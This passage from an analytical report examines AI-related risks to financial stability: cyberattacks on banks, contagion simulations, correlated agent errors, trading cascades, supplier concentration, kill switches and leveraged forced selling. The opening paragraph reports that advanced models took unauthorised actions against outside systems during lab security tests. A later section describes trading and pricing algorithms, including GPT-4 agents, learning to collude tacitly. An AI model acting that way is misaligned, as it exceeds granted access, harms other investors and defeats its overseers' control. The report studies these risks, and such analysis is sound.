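The lack of a disaster is only mildly reassuring. Most attackers are criminals who want to be paid, which requires a working payment system, so their past behaviour is weak evidence of what a hostile state would do in a war. Few people outside the developers also had access to the strongest models for much of 2026. Martin reports that advanced models took unauthorised actions against outside systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, with no attacker involved.

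### Estimates of the damage

*Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (World Economic Forum, 2024) reports the IMF's finding that the size of extreme losses from cyber incidents has more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A loss of that size would ruin a small bank, but JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, earns that much in less than three weeks. The IMF also found that depositors withdrew only modest amounts from smaller US banks after attacks. On this evidence, the direct cost of an attack is unlikely to cause a crisis. The larger danger is that payments stop and lenders lose confidence, which an insurance payout months later would not prevent.

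In *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (7 May 2026), the IMF argued that extreme losses from a cyberattack could make it hard for a firm to borrow, then raise doubts about its solvency, and finally disrupt wider markets as firms sell assets in a hurry. AI makes this more likely because attackers can use it to find and exploit the same weakness at many firms at once. The analysis gives no new loss figure or probability, so an asset owner can use it to design a scenario but not to decide how much capital to hold.

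*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026), published in September, simulates a cyber attack on a company that supplies AI to banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The simulation uses only invented data. It includes 60 AI vendors, 220 banks, nearly 2,500 links between vendors and banks, and 1,400 exposures between banks. The most widely used vendor serves 194 of the banks.

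On each simulated day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each vendor it shares a customer with, and an 18% chance of recovering. Its customers may become impaired, with impairment measured from 0 to 1, and banks that depend more on AI are at greater risk. A bank whose impairment reaches 0.4 starts to cause losses at banks with claims on it. A bank defaults when such losses exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

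| Where the attack starts | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One minor vendor | 12 | None |
| One mid-ranking vendor | 71 | $194 billion |
| One top vendor | 128 | $1.6 trillion |
| One top vendor, with patches taking twice as long | 152 | $2.3 trillion |
| Two top vendors | 187 | $3.0 trillion |

In the model, an attack on a top vendor causes about eight banks to default on average, and the $1.6 trillion loss equals roughly a quarter of all the banks' capital. Leytes also tested how other assumptions changed the loss that only one run in 20 exceeds. That loss rose by 31% when banks had 50% more exposures to one another and fell by 22% when they had 50% fewer. It rose by about 18% when 0.5% of an impaired bank's customers withdrew their deposits each day.

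Two assumptions produce much of this damage. Vendors infect one another very easily. Each shares a customer with about 41 others, so Leytes calculates the number that one compromised vendor would infect, if all the others were still healthy, as

R₀ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 23.

Measles is usually estimated to have a basic reproduction number of 12 to 18. In Leytes's model, an average attack on a top vendor compromises 43 of the 60 vendors at its peak. Leytes acknowledges that a real attack would spread through shared code or login systems, and two vendors with a customer in common may share neither.

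The model also converts technical trouble into credit losses. If a bank owes another $10 billion and the borrower's impairment reaches 0.5, the lender suffers a shock of $2.75 billion. A bank with faulty fraud screening would normally still repay its debts, so the dollar figures are not forecasts, as Leytes stresses. The comparisons are more useful, especially the finding that attacks on ten minor vendors together impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss. This suggests that supervisors should first find out which suppliers serve most of the banks and how quickly those suppliers can repair a flaw.

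### Whether defenders can keep up

Banks have some advantages over attackers. They can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers exploit them. The IMF notes that specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code because outsiders can't read it, though it expects this protection to weaken. In the long run, software that AI has checked before release should contain fewer flaws.

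Cyber risks to banks look worse over the next few years. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's November review, examines the balance between attack and defence. AI makes attacks cheaper and faster while protection becomes more expensive, according to a summary in EconoTimes, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Even well-defended banks are at risk because they depend on outside suppliers and may not have access to the best models.

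Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. A bank has to test each patch before installing it, because a faulty update can stop its systems just as an attack can. Suppose a bank can test and install 50 critical patches a month and receives 40. If AI doubles the number it receives to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 180 after half a year. A new patch then waits more than three months to be installed. The bank could test less thoroughly, but that would raise the risk of an outage like the one caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024.

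Many banks still run programs that their suppliers no longer update, and volunteers maintain some open-source software in their spare time. When someone finds a flaw in such software, there may be no patch to install. The bank then has to isolate the system from the rest of its network or replace it, which can take years.

The ECB's latest yearly review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of the banks it supervises (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). A deficiency is something that supervisors want a bank to fix, and it doesn't mean that an attacker could get in. Small banks have the most trouble because security staff and tools cost them nearly as much as they cost large banks. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee found that interruptions starting at small banks, those with less than $10 billion in assets, could impair a significant part of the US payment network.

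Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders only a little more time. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter and the developer can't take back. UK Finance (2026), the British banking industry's trade body, cited evidence in July that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the strongest ones. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

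If a gap of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it around October or November 2026. Euro area banks had to submit their action plans at about that time and could not have carried them out until well afterwards. Open-weight models also help defenders, especially banks outside the United States. According to the ESRB, Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models by July because of US export controls. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't risk losing access in this way. But an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, whereas a bank needs months to develop and test fixes for the flaws it finds.

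Banks can't rely on repairing every flaw before attackers exploit it. Adrian and colleagues recommend that banks also divide their networks into separate parts and restrict access, to limit how far an intruder can get, and practise restoring services. These measures are expensive, but they help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### The Bank of England's 2027 test

The Bank of England plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). CORST examines how firms and the wider sector would respond to an incident and restore their services, whereas an ordinary bank stress test estimates whether a bank has enough capital to survive a recession. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities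 to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

The Bank explains in *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* that participation in the test is voluntary and that it invites systemically important firms in rotation. It can also invite companies it does not regulate, but only as observers and advisers. Firms can therefore learn from the test where they depend on one another, but the test does not oblige a cloud or AI company to fix the problems found.

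It will also be slow. The Bank launched its 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, in April and will publish the findings in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the findings on frontier AI would appear in summer 2028, more than two years after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Two other exercises should produce results sooner. In December 2026 British financial authorities were due to rehearse how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme of security tests based on what real attackers can do, to reflect the new models. Business Quarter reports that regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on how their existing rules apply to cyber risk, but are not proposing new rules.

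## Financial firms that rely on the same models and agents

Financial firms that share AI can get into trouble at the same time, even if nobody attacks them. A lender, an insurer and a hedge fund may all run agents built on one developer's model, or trade against agents that respond to the same prices. This can happen in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What happens | What would stop it |
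|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Many firms use one model, or several models that make similar mistakes | They misjudge the same borrowers or the same news at once | Models that fail in different ways, and limits on what one model decides |
| Cascade | Agents react to prices and to one another's trades | One sale sets off others | Slower reactions, agents with different goals, trading halts |
| Learned collusion | A few algorithms trade against one another many times | They stop competing hard, and other investors get worse prices | More rivals, more varied algorithms |
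| Provider failure | Many services run on a few suppliers | The services stop together | Tested fallbacks and spare capacity elsewhere |

### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose financial firms run 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average ten fail. How far the number strays from ten depends on whether the failures are related. For N agents with failure probability p and a correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the number of failures is

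Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If the agents fail independently, ρ is zero, so the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. A day with 50 failures would practically never happen. If ρ is 0.2, the bracketed term is about 201 and the standard deviation rises to about 45.

This correlation could arise from a fault in a shared model that appears on one day in 21 and makes about 208 agents fail, with no failures on other days. The average is still ten failures a day, but a manager who tests the agents for ten days has a 61% chance of seeing none.

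Adding more agents doesn't remove the risk they share, just as adding holdings to a portfolio doesn't remove their common risk. With ρ at 0.2, the standard deviation of the proportion of agents that fail is at least 4.4 percentage points, however many agents there are.

Firms can lower ρ by using different models, though perhaps by less than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. But banks give their models different data, instructions and limits, which should reduce the correlation. Test questions are also very different from credit decisions, so these results may not apply to lending.

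### How one trade sets off another

Agents can also fail together because they react to one another. Suppose each sale pushes the price down a little and prompts n further sales on average. One sale from outside leads to n more, then n², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n).

At n = 0.5 the total is 2 sales, and at n = 0.9 it is 10. If n reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and selling continues until something else stops it, such as bargain hunters or a trading halt. Small changes in n matter most when n is high. Cutting n from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total by only a sixth.

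Statisticians model self-exciting cascades with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated that n in the market for S&P 500 futures rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007, as automated trading spread. *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same futures but allowed for reactions that last much longer, and found that n stayed close to one throughout. This disagreement over earlier automation suggests that the effect of AI agents on n will also be hard to measure.

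The flash crash of May 2010 was a fast cascade. According to US regulators, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading in that time, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth as the price fell. The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

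### From one agent to a population

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, build shared errors and cascades into one theory. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They start with the risk of a single agent and adapt the lender's formula for expected loss:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

An agent's blast radius is the amount it can affect. Suppose an agent has a blast radius of $50 million and a one in 10,000 chance each day of taking an action that destroys a fifth of it. Its expected harm is $1,000 a day, which a bank might accept. A thousand such agents have an expected harm of $1 million a day whether they fail separately or all at once, so expected harm doesn't measure the danger of many agents failing together.

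Nagaraj and Lee therefore turn to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. With the shared fault described above, expected shortfall approaches 21% of the agents as their number grows, compared with 1% if they failed independently. They prove that a common model sets a minimum expected shortfall that adding agents can't reduce. Separating agents from one another slows contagion, but only preventing the fault or reducing the shared dependence lowers that minimum. They also show that agents can create a common risk without sharing a fault if they defer to one another more under stress.

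The paper's boldest result is a proof that the chance of an irreversible event eventually happening is the same however firms monitor agents and intervene while they run. The paper concludes that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. But the proof assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action and that such actions arise independently of the controls, so the result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

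Those assumptions suit an instant, final payment, but not a payment that a bank can hold for an hour or a mistaken trade that an exchange can cancel. Nagaraj and Lee might count such a delay as prevention, in which case banks can prevent a good deal of harm without giving up a shared model.

Nagaraj and Lee's monograph is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. They show what follows if agents share a common shock, but not how large that shock is in today's markets. They call calibration to real deployments the central open problem.

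### When models trade, and when depositors run

Experiments give some idea of how AI traders behave. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. Players take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private clue that is right 70% of the time. In the basic version, the price already reflects the earlier trades, so players do best by following their private clues.

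The models made the rational choice in roughly 60% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about half for the professionals. They copied the crowd less often than people did. But they herded when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit in a version of the game where following others was profitable.

This is good evidence that language models are not necessarily more prone than people to follow a crowd. It is weaker evidence about markets, because the game gives each player a separate clue. In a market, many copies of a model may read the same news and all sell at once, even if none of them is imitating the others.

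*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated a market with agents told to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers. The market produced both sensible prices and bubbles, and the agents kept to their assigned strategies. Firms could therefore keep their agents diverse by giving them different instructions. However, an agent that follows its instructions may also stick to a strategy that has stopped working.

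Bank runs are a harder test, because a depositor who expects others to withdraw does better by withdrawing too. In *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013) had groups of people play depositors and varied the share who had to wait for waiting to earn more than withdrawing. Groups settled on waiting when the required share was half, and ended in a run when it was at least 80%. In between, either could happen. A learning algorithm that copied successful choices and sometimes experimented produced a similar pattern in simulations of the game.

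In a later experiment, Arifovic and Jiang showed players random announcements about how many people would withdraw. The announcements contained no information about the bank, but in the uncertain middle range they could start or stop a run. A widely used AI model could have the same effect. If most depositors' agents gave the same advice, depositors would coordinate on waiting or withdrawing, and if they withdrew, the bank would have little time to respond.

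Bank runs can already happen quickly without AI agents. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted.

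### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading algorithms can also cause harm by trading too cautiously. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8 and each earns $16,000. If they collude, each buys 3,000, the price rises by only $6 and each earns $18,000. The investors who sell to them get $2 less per share, and the price ends further from the share's true value.

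Such a deal is hard to keep. If one trader buys 4,500 shares while the other sticks to 3,000, the cheat earns $20,250 and the other $13,500. Human traders would have to agree on a way to punish cheating, and that agreement is illegal and leaves evidence.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that trading algorithms could reach a collusive outcome without any agreement. The paper simulated a market in which several informed traders used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and tracks how profitable each has been. The algorithms were not told to cooperate and could not communicate, yet they earned more than competing traders would, and prices became less informative.

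They did this in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, the algorithms could infer from the price whether a rival had traded aggressively. They learned to hold back, and to punish a rival that didn't by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot of random trading, the price no longer revealed aggressive trades, but the algorithms became too cautious because of a shared flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive order lost money through bad luck, the algorithm lowered that order's score and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the order was usually profitable.

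A regulator can't use the same rule to fix both the shared learning flaw and punishment strategies. More varied algorithms should help against the flaw, because it depends on traders learning in the same biased way. They may do less against punishment strategies, where a larger number of rivals matters more. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a product market in which two pricing algorithms captured about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn, while four captured just over half.

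Language models start with much more knowledge than earlier pricing algorithms, which weakens the usual objection that algorithms learn to collude too slowly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that GPT-4 agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Calvano and colleagues' earlier algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds on average, in a market that hardly changed. At one round a second, that is 36 US trading days.

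These results come from simulations with few traders, and real markets have many more. Collusion would cost a pension fund a little on each trade for years, but that alone isn't a systemic risk. It could become one if markets came to depend on a few algorithms that all stopped trading, or began to punish one another, at the same time.

### Who supplies the models

The United Kingdom has the best data on shared suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms in 2024 and 2026. In 2024, outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses. The three most common suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers that firms named, 44% of model suppliers and 33% of data suppliers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

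In 2026 third-party AI was present in 53% of high-materiality systems, those most important to the UK financial firms using them (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

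The two surveys don't measure a trend exactly because one figure covers all AI uses and the other covers only the most important systems. The 2026 cloud figure also includes other computing services. The 79% is the three suppliers' share of relationships, not of work, so a firm that uses all three for small tasks adds three relationships.

European and global data are patchier. The European Central Bank warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". Its special feature, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), draws on surveys of banks and investment funds. EconoTimes reports that these surveys use different definitions and populations, so their results aren't directly comparable. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (Financial Stability Board, 2025)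 found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data.

A provider can fail through a technical fault, bankruptcy, a court order or an attack. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud data centres in Virginia disrupted services for much of the day, including those of Lloyds Bank and the brokerage Robinhood. The outage caused no financial crisis, partly because customers could wait a few hours. Waiting would be harder if the failed service approved payments or managed a fund's risk during a market fall.

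Many firms would plan to switch to another AI provider if theirs went down, but those plans can fail when many firms switch at once. Suppose one provider serves 40% of banks' AI requests and two others serve 30% each. If the largest fails, the other two need two-thirds more capacity to cover its requests. If they have only 10% to spare, about a third of all requests go unanswered. Each bank's fallback plan may still look sound to its own supervisor when reviewed in isolation.

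Some supervisors can now oversee suppliers directly. In November 2025 EU authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers to finance. It named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. AllMind's news summary *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that in April 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee was pressing the British government to bring major AI and cloud firms into a similar regime by the end of the year.

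### How much firms let agents do

Most firms use agents, but few let them act freely. Business Quarter reports that, of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

Fewer than 10% of the surveyed firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices. The percentages also give every firm equal weight, although two very large banks with autonomous agents could matter more than 50 small ones.

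In March 2026 the Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for lending, insurance underwriting or core trading. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says one main reason was that firms thought the models too unpredictable to justify the likely gain. That restraint could disappear quickly as models improve. The committee also noted that firms might deploy agents without considering the harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements. By November it still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. Cascades and collusion among AI agents are therefore mostly future risks, but firms already depend on a few suppliers.

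### Do banks that adopt AI already move together?

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) appears to show that shared AI has already tied banks together. Kikuchi linked the filings and regulatory data of 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and estimated that adopting generative AI lowered a bank's return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. But a bank's return tended to be higher when similar banks adopted AI, especially among large banks. Kikuchi concludes from this that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled", so that a fault in a popular model could hit many banks at once.

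The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its filings mention generative AI, but a bank can mention AI only as a risk, and one that uses AI may leave it out of its filings. Kikuchi's theoretical equation for coupling includes overlap in AI suppliers, but the network used in the estimates links banks of similar size and doesn't measure that overlap. The outcome is profitability, so the results don't show whether banks made the same errors or suffered losses together.

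Similar banks' profits can move together for other reasons. Kikuchi's causal estimate starts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which came during the fastest rise in US interest rates in decades and a few months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The rate rises and the bank's failure affected other banks differently depending on their size and funding. Kikuchi compares adopters with other banks that had similar earlier trends, which helps, but the comparison can't remove the effect of a later shock that hit adopters harder.

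The size of the effect is also suspicious. Kikuchi finds that AI adoption lowered the return on assets by 0.46 percentage points. If that is a yearly figure, a bank with $10 billion of assets earned $46 million less a year, about 40% of the typical profit for a US bank of that size. Early AI projects are unlikely to have cost that much. Banks may well be adopting the same AI, but this study can't show that it has made them riskier.

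### Why AI might make finance safer

Firms made shared errors long before they used AI. In the years before 2008, investors worldwide relied on three rating agencies, which gave high grades to mortgage bonds that later defaulted. The correlated errors of AI models should therefore be compared with those of people and older models.

Suppose 1,000 human decision-makers each have a 3% chance of making a serious error, and the correlation between their errors is 0.05. They make 30 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 39. If 1,000 AI agents have a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.2, they make 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. Average losses fall by two-thirds, but bad days stay about as bad. If the AI agents' correlation were 0.1, the standard deviation would fall to about 32, so both the average and the spread would be lower than for humans. AI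 can therefore improve risk control if firms keep the correlation between its errors low enough.

There is some evidence that AI improves individual decisions. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) found that machine learning predicted US mortgage defaults somewhat more accurately than a standard statistical model. Hansen and Lee's trading game suggests that AI may also reduce herding. Central banks could use AI too, for instance to simulate how firms would interact in a crisis and spot crowded positions earlier.

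### Circuit breakers for agents

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented them as an idea to explore rather than a firm proposal. In September the Bank's governor called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

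Ordinary circuit breakers have a mixed record. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market kept working. China introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016. Both were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and on the second of these the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the system. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt, and AI agents could do so faster.

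A halt also must be applied from a central place. Adrian (2026), in a paper for an ECB forum, warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where AI could bring faster trading. Members of a public-private group that advises the Bank of England also raised the concern that agents may act too quickly for existing kill switches and the people who operate them (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

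Switching off only the AI agents would be more precise, but it could make a fall worse. If agents place 60% of the buy orders and 40% of the sell orders, removing them leaves 40 buy orders for every 60 sell orders. A fund whose agent stops halfway through a set of trades may also be left with a large unhedged position. And an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter reports that firms still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

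Breeden also suggests designing agents to be less likely to need stopping, for example by including public policy goals among their objectives. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, which puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to learn which design features cause herding. If different instructions are enough to keep agents from selling together, regulators could test whether instructions vary enough between firms before the agents are deployed. They would have to compare agents across firms, because a bank can test its own agent thoroughly without learning that its competitors' agents would make the same trade.

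## How losses spread through leverage, redemptions and public debt

Debt can force funds to sell at the same time, whatever caused their first losses, and so can clients who all want their money back. This can happen even if the funds don't use identical AI agents.

### Why a loss of 5 leads to a sale of 20

Suppose a hedge fund has assets of 100, of which it borrowed 80. Its equity is 20, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 5. The assets then lose 5 in value. The fund still owes 80, so its equity falls to 15 and its leverage rises to 6.3. To return to leverage of 5 it must cut its assets to 75, which means selling 20 and repaying that much debt. In general,

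forced sale = (leverage − 1) × loss.

After the same loss, a fund with leverage of 2 would sell only 5, and a fund with no debt would not have to sell anything.

When a fund sells assets, it may push prices down further, so that it loses money on what it still holds and has to sell again. How far this goes depends on how easily the market absorbs the sales.

| Price fall for every 10 the fund sells | Total sold | Equity left, out of 20 |
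|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 |
| 1% | 28 | 13 |
| 3% | 58 | 5.6 |

In the last row, the fund loses more than 14, mostly from its own selling. Other funds with the same assets also lose money, and those with debt start selling too. A fund could avoid selling by accepting higher leverage for a while and waiting for prices to recover, but only if its lenders agree.

### Margin calls

A margin call is a lender's demand for more cash or collateral after the borrower's holdings lose value. The borrower often has a day or less to pay, so it sells whatever it can sell quickly. A fund that has lost money on AI shares may sell government bonds, gold or shares in a healthy supermarket chain, so a fall in AI shares can lower prices in markets unrelated to AI.

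Lenders can also force sales when prices have not moved. Hedge funds often finance government bonds through repo, in which they sell a bond and agree to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short-term loan with the bond as collateral. The lender advances a little less than the bond is worth, and traders call the difference a haircut. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs only $2 of its own money to hold $100 of bonds. If a nervous lender raises the haircut to 4%, the fund must find another $2 or sell half its bonds.

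Hedge funds' leveraged activity in the repo market for gilts (British government bonds) reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). A small number of mostly US-managed funds did most of it, and they had to renew their loans very often.

Pension funds can become forced sellers too. By 2022 many British schemes had borrowed against gilts to match the pensions they would owe decades later. When the government announced large unfunded tax cuts that September, gilt prices fell sharply and lenders demanded collateral. The schemes sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Higher yields had improved many schemes' long-term finances by reducing the present value of future pensions, but the schemes couldn't raise cash fast enough. The Bank of England ended the spiral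 by buying £19.3 billion of gilts.

### Investors who want their money back

A fund with no debt may still have to sell assets if its investors withdraw their money. This is most dangerous for funds whose assets have no reliable market price, such as private loans.

Suppose a private credit fund has 100 units and values them at $1 each, although its loans would now sell for only $90 in total. If the owners of 20 units withdraw at the published price, the fund pays out $20 and has $70 left for 80 units, or 87.5 cents each. If the owners of 40 units withdraw, the remaining units are worth about 83 cents each. Investors therefore have the same reason to leave early as depositors in a bank run.

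Funds usually use cash and easily sold assets to pay the first investors who withdraw. If a fund holds 20% cash and 80% loans, and a fifth of its investors leave, those who stay own only loans. The fund can limit withdrawals, as some private credit funds did in 2026. That protects the remaining investors, but it also shifts pressure to other markets and funds. A pension scheme that can't withdraw its money still has pensions to pay, so it may sell shares instead. Investors in similar funds may also rush to withdraw before those funds impose limits. The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that rising leverage and redemption pressures could expose liquidity problems in investment funds.

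### How the losses reach banks

Large banks lend to hedge funds through units called prime brokers, which also hold the funds' securities. If a bank has lent 80 against shares worth 100, it loses money only if the shares fall by more than 20% before it can sell them. The bank is safest if it makes margin calls early and sells fast, but this makes the fall worse for everyone else.

Banks sometimes sell a failing client's shares too slowly to avoid large losses. Archegos, a private investment firm, built up huge positions in a few shares with money from several banks, none of which could see the total. When it failed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion in total. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, while some rivals that sold sooner lost almost nothing. In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that hedge funds had significantly increased their leverage in shares, which created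 risks for prime brokers and for other markets where those funds trade.

Banks also borrow from non-banks, which keep deposits with them and buy their short-term debt. The European Central Bank listed this growing dependence among its main concerns in November 2025. Funds that face margin calls withdraw their deposits, so a bank could lose funding the same day its hedge fund borrowers get into trouble.

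Euro area banks' direct lending to AI companies is small by comparison. By June 2026 they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). This is roughly 2% of the core capital of the banks the ECB supervises, though the figure excludes some loans booked outside the euro area. The companies had not yet drawn about €11 billion of the committed money. If they drew it all in a crisis, when other lenders had refused to lend to them, the banks' outstanding loans to them would nearly double.

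### The sell-off of November 2026

US technology shares peaked on 6 October 2026. The Nasdaq fell by 5.5% on 5 November after Democratic gains in the midterm elections raised fears of tougher scrutiny of AI and data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). In the week to 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite lost 10%, or more than $4 trillion of market value. Nvidia's shares fell by 23% and Taiwan's main index by 17.5%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025*.

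Hedge funds lost more than 3% on average that week and cut their borrowing. Goldman Sachs found that funds that bet on some shares and against others had reduced their net exposure close to its lowest level since before the pandemic. The Bank of England concluded that hedge funds had amplified the market moves by reducing their borrowing, but that spillovers to other markets had been limited.

Government bonds held up well. On 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell by 3.7%, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.05% to as low as 4.91%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). A fall of that size raises the bond's price by about 1%. UK government bonds (gilts) continued to trade normally, with the gap between buying and selling prices within its historical range. Investors also distinguished to some extent between AI and the rest of the economy, since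 shares in makers and sellers of everyday goods rose on 20 November.

The spread was limited, but IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) reports that the selling also reached cryptocurrencies, metals and emerging markets. Bitcoin fell by 5.1%. This fits the pattern of funds selling what they can, though investors may simply have become more cautious about all risky assets.

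Prices then partly recovered. The S&P 500 closed at 6,910 on 20 November and stood at about 7,183 on the 26th, according to the market data in Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The rise made up for all of that Friday's loss, but not for the losses of the preceding days.

The episode tested forced selling by hedge funds, but only mildly. At its low on 20 November, the S&P 500 was between 10% and 13% below its peak, compared with a fall of about half after the dot-com boom. Falling government bond prices did not add to the losses, and the slump was too short to show whether investors would keep withdrawing from credit funds month after month or whether data-centre borrowers could refinance in a bad market. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England expects that, in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead global investors to cut their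 borrowing in other markets too, including government bonds. Analysts at JPMorgan also warned that hedge funds still held more shares than they usually do at the end of a severe sell-off, so they had more left to sell. But funds that have repaid debt are safer in the next shock. At leverage of 3, the fund in the first example would have had to sell 10 instead of 20.

### Why public debt matters

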